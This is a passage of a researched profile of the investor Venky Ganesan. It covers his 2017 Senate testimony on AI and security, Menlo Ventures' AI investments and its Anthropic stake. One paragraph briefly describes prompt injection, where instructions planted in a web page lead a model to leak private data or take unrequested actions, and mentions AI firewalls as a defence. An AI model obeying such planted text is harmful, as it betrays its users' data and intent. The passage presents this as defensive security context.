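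He then wrote that general-purpose AI was not close and that "no credible expert" expected it before 2045. The claim about experts was wrong when he wrote it. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already reported a survey in which the median respondent gave even odds that machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2040. Grace and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and a 10% chance by 2025. That paper came out two months after the hearing, so Ganesan could not have read it, but the researchers had answered in 2016.

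The larger survey would have supported him if he had written that most experts expected general-purpose AI after 2045. But he did not tell the senators that a minority of researchers saw a real chance of it within ten years.

His own forecast that general-purpose AI was a long way off was common in 2017 but now looks doubtful. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher bar than general-purpose AI, and the date is 17 years earlier than his.

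Ganesan advised the committee to think of "Man plus Machine" instead of man against machine. Companies received far more security alerts than their staff could investigate, and AI could handle the routine ones while experienced people took the serious ones. IBM's witness, Caleb Barlow, said a single operations center averaged 200,000 security events a day. "Man plus Machine" was a sensible description of the tools of 2017, and Grobman used much the same idea. Ganesan did not discuss what would happen to this division of work once machines could also do the experts' share.

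Ganesan thought attackers could make some progress with machine learning, but that a machine able to break into any system was far off. He wrote that most experts believed tricking people into clicking on bad links worked so well that there was "little incentive" to pay for expensive AI research, but he named none of them. The NVCA included this passage in its press release. Grobman told the same hearing that attackers were starting to use AI to pick their victims, and that they often adopted new technology faster than defenders. His employer sold security products, which gave him a reason to stress the danger but also more direct access to the evidence.

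The two accounts are partly compatible. Choosing victims with AI does not take a costly research program, and in 2017 a criminal probably did get more for his money from a fake email. But Ganesan wrongly treated AI as an alternative to exploiting human error, when it could also help an attacker find the right person to fool. He also assumed that attackers would have to pay for the research themselves, although they could wait for technology companies to do it and then use the results. By November 2026, organizations were racing to patch software flaws that AI had found, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. An attacker who finds such a flaw first may not need anyone to click on anything. Ganesan wrote "currently", so his claim was defensible for 2017, but it was poor guidance for senators planning ahead.

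Senator Ted Cruz asked how AI would change security over the next decade. Ganesan answered that this was a "golden age of AI" that would lead to impressive results in 15 to 20 years, then turned to the shortage of talent. He said Facebook and Google were spending millions of dollars to hire the best people, and that America should attract such people from all over the world to study, stay and start companies. This was the NVCA's position on immigration, and Ganesan had himself come to America to study, stayed and started a company.

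### Other posts

Ganesan is on the Board of Overseers of the Hoover Institution, a public policy research center at Stanford University. Members watch over the institution's strategy, finances and independence within Stanford, and advise its senior managers, according to the Hoover Institution's *Overseers*. They meet twice a year, at Stanford and in Washington. The board has more than 100 members, including the investors Mary Meeker and Douglas Leone, so one member's influence is probably small. Serving on it does not mean that Ganesan writes Hoover's research or supports everything it publishes.

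He has also served on the Stanford Athletic Board and as president of the India Community Center, a nonprofit in Silicon Valley.

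## AI companies and Menlo's stake in Anthropic, 2018–2026

Ganesan backed Aisera a year after he told the Senate that general-purpose AI was decades away. Among his listed investments, Aisera is the earliest that Menlo now presents as an AI company. He had backed four more by 2025. All five sell software for a particular job, such as answering support requests or blocking fraudulent email. His colleague Matt Murphy led Menlo's best-known AI investment, in Anthropic, which builds the general-purpose Claude models.

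### AI companies in his portfolio

Menlo Ventures lists the round in which it first invested in each company, but not what it paid or what the companies are worth now. The board seats below come from Ganesan's biography under Menlo's February 2026 post, *Menlo's 2026 AI Cyber Summit*.

| Company | What it sells | Menlo's first round | Ganesan on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisera | Automated customer service and internal support | Series A, 2018 | Yes |
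| Abnormal AI | Email security | Series B, 2020 | Yes |
| Prodigal | Analysis of customer conversations for lenders and debt collectors | Series A, 2021 | No |
| ConverzAI | Virtual recruiters for staffing agencies | Series A, 2024 | Yes |
| Aurascape | Security for companies' use of AI | Series A, 2025 | Yes |

His other six seats were at Appdome, Bitsight, MealPal, Obsidian Security, Sonrai Security and Unravel Data. Such lists can be out of date. His biography under Menlo Ventures' *Security for AI* (2024) still listed him on the boards of StackRox and Breather more than two years after both companies were sold.

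Menlo Ventures (2025) described Ganesan's two main themes as "AI for security" and "security for AI" in a presentation to the Washington State Investment Board, which invests the state's pension money. The firm credited him with leading the investments in Abnormal and Bitsight, which it called early leaders in AI for security.

Older email filters compare each message with a list of known threats, such as bad links and infected attachments, but a forged invoice may contain neither. Abnormal's software learns how an organization normally works, including who talks to whom, when people work and how the company handles invoices, and looks for messages that don't fit. Menlo described the general method in its post on the summit, where Abnormal's chief executive, Evan Reiser, gave the keynote. Suppose a supplier that always bills from one address writes at midnight from a slightly different one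 and asks for payment to a new bank account. Each detail is unusual for that supplier, so the software can hold the message back even if nobody has seen the trick before.

Menlo Ventures argued that attackers can't copy this advantage because they don't know how a company behaves. That is true of outsiders, but a criminal who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can read years of real invoices and imitate them. Ganesan himself had warned the senators that intruders could hide in a network for months. The new bank account would still look odd, so the method should help, though less than Menlo suggested.

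Aurascape deals with the risks of a company's own AI use. For example, an employee may paste customer records into a chatbot that the security team doesn't know anyone uses. Aurascape is meant to secure this use, stop data from leaking and help the company comply with its obligations, according to Menlo Ventures' *Investing in Aurascape*. Mayfield invested before Menlo, leading a $12.8 million seed round when Aurascape spun out of Auradine, which Mayfield had already backed, according to Mayfield's *Partnering with Aurascape.ai to Transform Cybersecurity for Generative AI* (2024).

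Ganesan was one of four Menlo investors named under *Security for AI*, which made the case for AI security companies in February 2024. The dangers it described included prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, to make the model reveal private data or take an action its user never asked for. Menlo expected customers to start with tools that catalog their AI systems, then add tools that record inputs and outputs, and finally buy protection against attacks. Menlo was most excited about "AI firewalls", which check a model's inputs and outputs, and named Robust Intelligence, Lakera and Prompt Security as promising makers.

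Menlo's next investment of this kind under Ganesan's name was not in any of the three. His colleague Deedy Das says in Sourcery's *Inside Anthropic's $100M Anthology Fund w/ Menlo Ventures* that almost no iconic company has come from an investor's chosen theme.

### How Menlo came to own part of Anthropic

Menlo first bought Anthropic shares in 2023. The firm recalls in *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026) that Anthropic had no product or revenue at the time and that many people thought the race to build language models was already over. Spark Capital led that year's $450 million Series C, which valued Anthropic at $4.5 billion, according to a Reuters report in VCCircle, *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* (2026). The title of 20VC's interview with Murphy, *Leading Anthropic's First Ever Round* (2026), is therefore misleading.

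In November 2023 Menlo raised $1.35 billion for two new funds. Murphy said the focus would be on fledgling AI companies, not later-stage investment, according to PYMNTS's *Menlo Ventures Raises $1.35 Billion for Fledgling AI Firms*. The next year Menlo led Anthropic's $750 million Series D, which quadrupled the company's valuation to $18.4 billion. It was Menlo's largest investment yet, and paying for all of it from the new funds would have taken more than half their money.

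Menlo raised much of the money through a special-purpose vehicle, an entity that pools investors' money for a single deal. Limited partners who wanted more of Anthropic could invest in the vehicle on top of what they had promised to Menlo's funds. Such a vehicle has no other investments to offset the loss if the company fails. Shawn Carolan, another of Menlo's managing partners, called the deal a "bet-the-firm moment", according to The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet* (2026).

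The Next Web puts the vehicle at about $500 million and says another $250 million came from Menlo's own fund and from insiders, which adds up to the whole Series D. Reuters puts the vehicle alone at $750 million. Reuters may have treated the whole round as the vehicle, or it may have added two vehicles together, since Menlo's presentation to the Washington board shows that Menlo had a second one by June 2025. Menlo says it has also invested in every later round. Fenwick, the law firm that represented the lead investor in the $3.5 billion Series E, lists Menlo among that round's participants. Menlo invested more than $1 billion in total.

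Efrati wondered in *VCs Are Acting Strangely in OpenAI and Anthropic Deals* why investors known for backing young startups were paying so much for Anthropic's Series D. The planned valuation was $15 billion or more, at least 75 times Anthropic's annualized revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $200 million a year. By October 2026 annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion, so even a valuation of $1.5 trillion was less than 19 times revenue. Menlo's investment paid off, but Efrati's doubts were reasonable, because hardly any company increases its revenue 400-fold in under three years.

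Menlo's 2026 announcement, its 2025 presentation and The Next Web all credit Murphy with leading the Anthropic investment. The announcement describes Ganesan and another partner, Rama Sekhar, as anchors of the firm's work in cybersecurity and AI infrastructure. None of the three sources gives Ganesan's view of the Anthropic deal. In September 2025 he, Murphy and Carolan were the firm's three managing partners and made up its management committee. If he already held that position in early 2024, he very probably had a say in a decision the whole firm depended on, but that would not mean he found the company or negotiated the deal.

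### The Anthology Fund and the 2026 funds

In July 2024 Menlo and Anthropic launched the Anthology Fund to back young AI companies. Despite its name, it is not a separate fund. Menlo reserved $100 million from its existing funds and, according to its Menlo Ventures presentation, planned to divide the money by stage:

- $20 million for 35 to 40 companies at the earliest stage, before a seed round
- $40 million for seven to ten seed investments
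- $40 million for two or three Series A or B investments

The companies receive $25,000 in credits for Anthropic's models, quarterly meetings with its executives, early information about its product plans and space in Menlo's offices. In return, Menlo hears about promising teams before they become expensive, and Anthropic's name helps Menlo win deals that other investors want. Murphy leads the program. Sourcery names Ganesan as one of six Menlo partners on the team but does not connect him with any specific investment.

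The Next Web reported that by June 2026 Menlo had invested about $250 million through Anthology, far more than the original $100 million, in more than 60 companies. Of these companies, Microsoft had bought Fintool, Cursor had bought Graphite, and Cisco had announced that it intended to buy Astrix Security. Menlo does not give the prices, so the three deals are of little use in estimating the program's returns.

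Being close to Anthropic also has a drawback for founders, because a startup that builds on Claude depends on a supplier that could enter its market. In his 20VC interview, Murphy explained why he thought Anthropic was no threat to Legora, a legal software company that Menlo had also backed.

Ganesan had a clearer part in raising Menlo's next two funds. He and Murphy presented the plans to the Washington State Investment Board's private markets committee on September 4, 2025, according to the *Private Markets Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). The board had invested with Menlo since 1981 and had received more than $1 billion from the firm over the previous 15 years. Its outside adviser, Albourne, liked Menlo's focus on AI but warned that it brought some concentration risk, meaning many of the investments could fall in value together. The committee recommended investing up to $375 million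 in the two funds.

Menlo was then aiming for $650 million in one fund and $850 million in the other. On June 23, 2026, it announced that it had raised $3 billion, twice the combined target and the most it had ever raised. Menlo Ventures XVII invests in seed and Series A rounds, while Menlo Inflection IV invests from Series B onward. Menlo was already backing companies much further along than the fledgling ones Murphy spoke of in 2023. In the year before the announcement, it put $100 million each into the coding company Lovable, the music generator Suno and the dictation company Wispr, according to The Next Web.

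### What the Anthropic stake is worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. They had sold for $83 in the offering and closed that day at $97.17. Menlo held nearly 1.5% of the company, according to an unnamed person familiar with the investment cited by Reuters. VCCircle gives three market values for Anthropic, so the value of Menlo's stake depends on which is used.

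| Anthropic's market value | How Reuters describes it | 1.5% of it | Multiple of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 trillion | Outstanding shares at the close | $19.5 billion | 19.5 |
| $1.5 trillion | Valuation when trading began | $22.5 billion | 22.5 |
| $1.8 trillion | Fully diluted shares at the close | $27 billion | 27 |

The last two columns are slightly too high, because Menlo held a little less than 1.5% and had paid a little more than $1 billion. "Fully diluted" means also counting shares that do not exist yet, such as those employees can get by exercising stock options. At the closing price, $1.8 trillion implies about 18.5 billion shares. At the offering price, those shares would be worth just over $1.5 trillion, so that figure is probably fully diluted as well.

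This matters because Menlo owns a fixed number of shares. They were worth about $27 billion at the close if Menlo held 1.5% of the fully diluted total, or about $19.5 billion if it held 1.5% of the shares that already existed. Reuters does not specify which total the 1.5% refers to, and its estimate of "over $20 billion" is suitably cautious. In June, Bloomberg's sources had put the stake at about $14 billion, also nearly 1.5% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation at the time.

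Anthropic's valuation rose about 80-fold between the Series D and the listing, far more than Menlo's overall multiple. At the Series D price, $750 million bought about 4% of the company. Menlo kept buying but ended up with less than half that percentage because Anthropic issued many new shares to other investors. Menlo also paid more for the shares it bought later. It still got much more for its money than later investors such as Lightspeed, which invested more than $3 billion and held just over 2%. Each dollar Menlo invested bought roughly twice as much of Anthropic as each dollar from Lightspeed.

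All these figures are the value of shares, which limited partners cannot spend until Menlo sells the shares or distributes them. By June 2025, the Washington board had put $80 million into Menlo's two Anthropic vehicles and received nothing back. Menlo valued the board's holding at $128 million, 1.6 times its cost. Anthropic's valuation had more than tripled since the Series D, so the board had probably invested much of its money later, at a higher price.

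The listing allows Menlo to sell its shares, but early investors in a newly listed company usually have to wait several months. Selling a very large holding quickly can also push down the price, and newly listed shares can fall sharply, as Rover's did. Menlo's eventual return could be well above or below the first day's figure.

Ganesan probably has a large personal financial interest in the outcome. If Menlo took the usual 20% of a $20 billion profit, it would receive $4 billion. However, funds that invest in a single company often have different terms from ordinary funds, and Menlo has not disclosed how its partners divide their share.

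### His remarks on AI

Menlo's press release about the $3 billion, published by Venture Capital Access Online as *Menlo Ventures Raises $3B for AI* (2026), quotes Ganesan as saying that "strong portfolios attract strong founders". He adds that every company Menlo backs makes the whole network smarter, and that being close to the leading companies is an advantage "capital alone can't buy". The firm's own announcement includes nearly the same sentences without attributing them to him, so they are best read as Menlo's sales pitch, which he was willing to endorse.

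Anthropic's history is the best argument against Ganesan. Sequoia turned the company down at lower prices but was still able to make its first investment in early 2026, at a much higher price, and had put in $3 billion by the listing. Ganesan's case is stronger for very young companies, which need less money and can choose among investors, but the founders of an AI startup may also worry about sharing an investor with their competitors.

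When asked about an AI bubble, Ganesan replied, "That's a natural part of any technology cycle", according to The Next Web. He said Menlo protected itself by being disciplined about the size of its funds and concentrating on the best companies it could find. Bill Gurley of Benchmark, another Silicon Valley venture firm, also thinks that waves of new technology create bubbles, but he predicted that dozens of companies would be unable to sustain their spending and would have to cut it and accept lower valuations or risk failure, Fortune (2026) reported.

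Ganesan's answer does not address this danger. Even a natural bubble can ruin investors who buy near the top, and he had argued in Outlook Business that venture capitalists fail mostly because of bad timing. The claim of discipline is also hard to reconcile with raising twice the target. Concentrating on a few companies helps if Menlo chooses well, but it makes mistakes more expensive, as Albourne's warning implied. Ganesan's colleague Das told Sourcery that he could not see how anyone could justify a billion-dollar seed investment.

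Menlo has sounded more confident over time. In September 2025, its representatives told the Washington board that the AI investment cycle was in its "early to mid-stages". Nine months later, when the firm announced its new funds, Murphy called it "incredibly early". At the Washington meeting, Ganesan spoke about intense global competition for AI talent. Asked about staff turnover, he said Menlo would keep its people through its culture, incentives and financial planning.

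His public position on security has changed since 2017, when he told the senators that attackers had little reason to pay for AI research. The Menlo Ventures post of February 2026, which names him and three colleagues at the end, warned that attackers were automating work that defenders still did by hand. It reported that government-backed hackers were using AI mostly for phishing and simple scripts, but forecast that attacks would grow in number and variety over the next two years. It also said that companies that delayed buying AI defenses would fall "irreversibly behind".

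The warning about attackers was sound, and by November organizations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. The claim about delay is much weaker, because a company that waits a year may suffer a serious breach in the meantime but can still buy the same software afterward, perhaps in a better version. Menlo had an obvious reason to encourage haste, and the post ended by directing security managers to its portfolio companies.

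Ganesan seems to have said little in public since 2023 about AI regulation, AI's effect on jobs, or the risk of people losing control of advanced systems. Posts under his name discuss safety mainly in terms of hackers and leaked data. The effect on jobs is relevant to his own portfolio because ConverzAI sells virtual recruiters to an industry that employs human recruiters.
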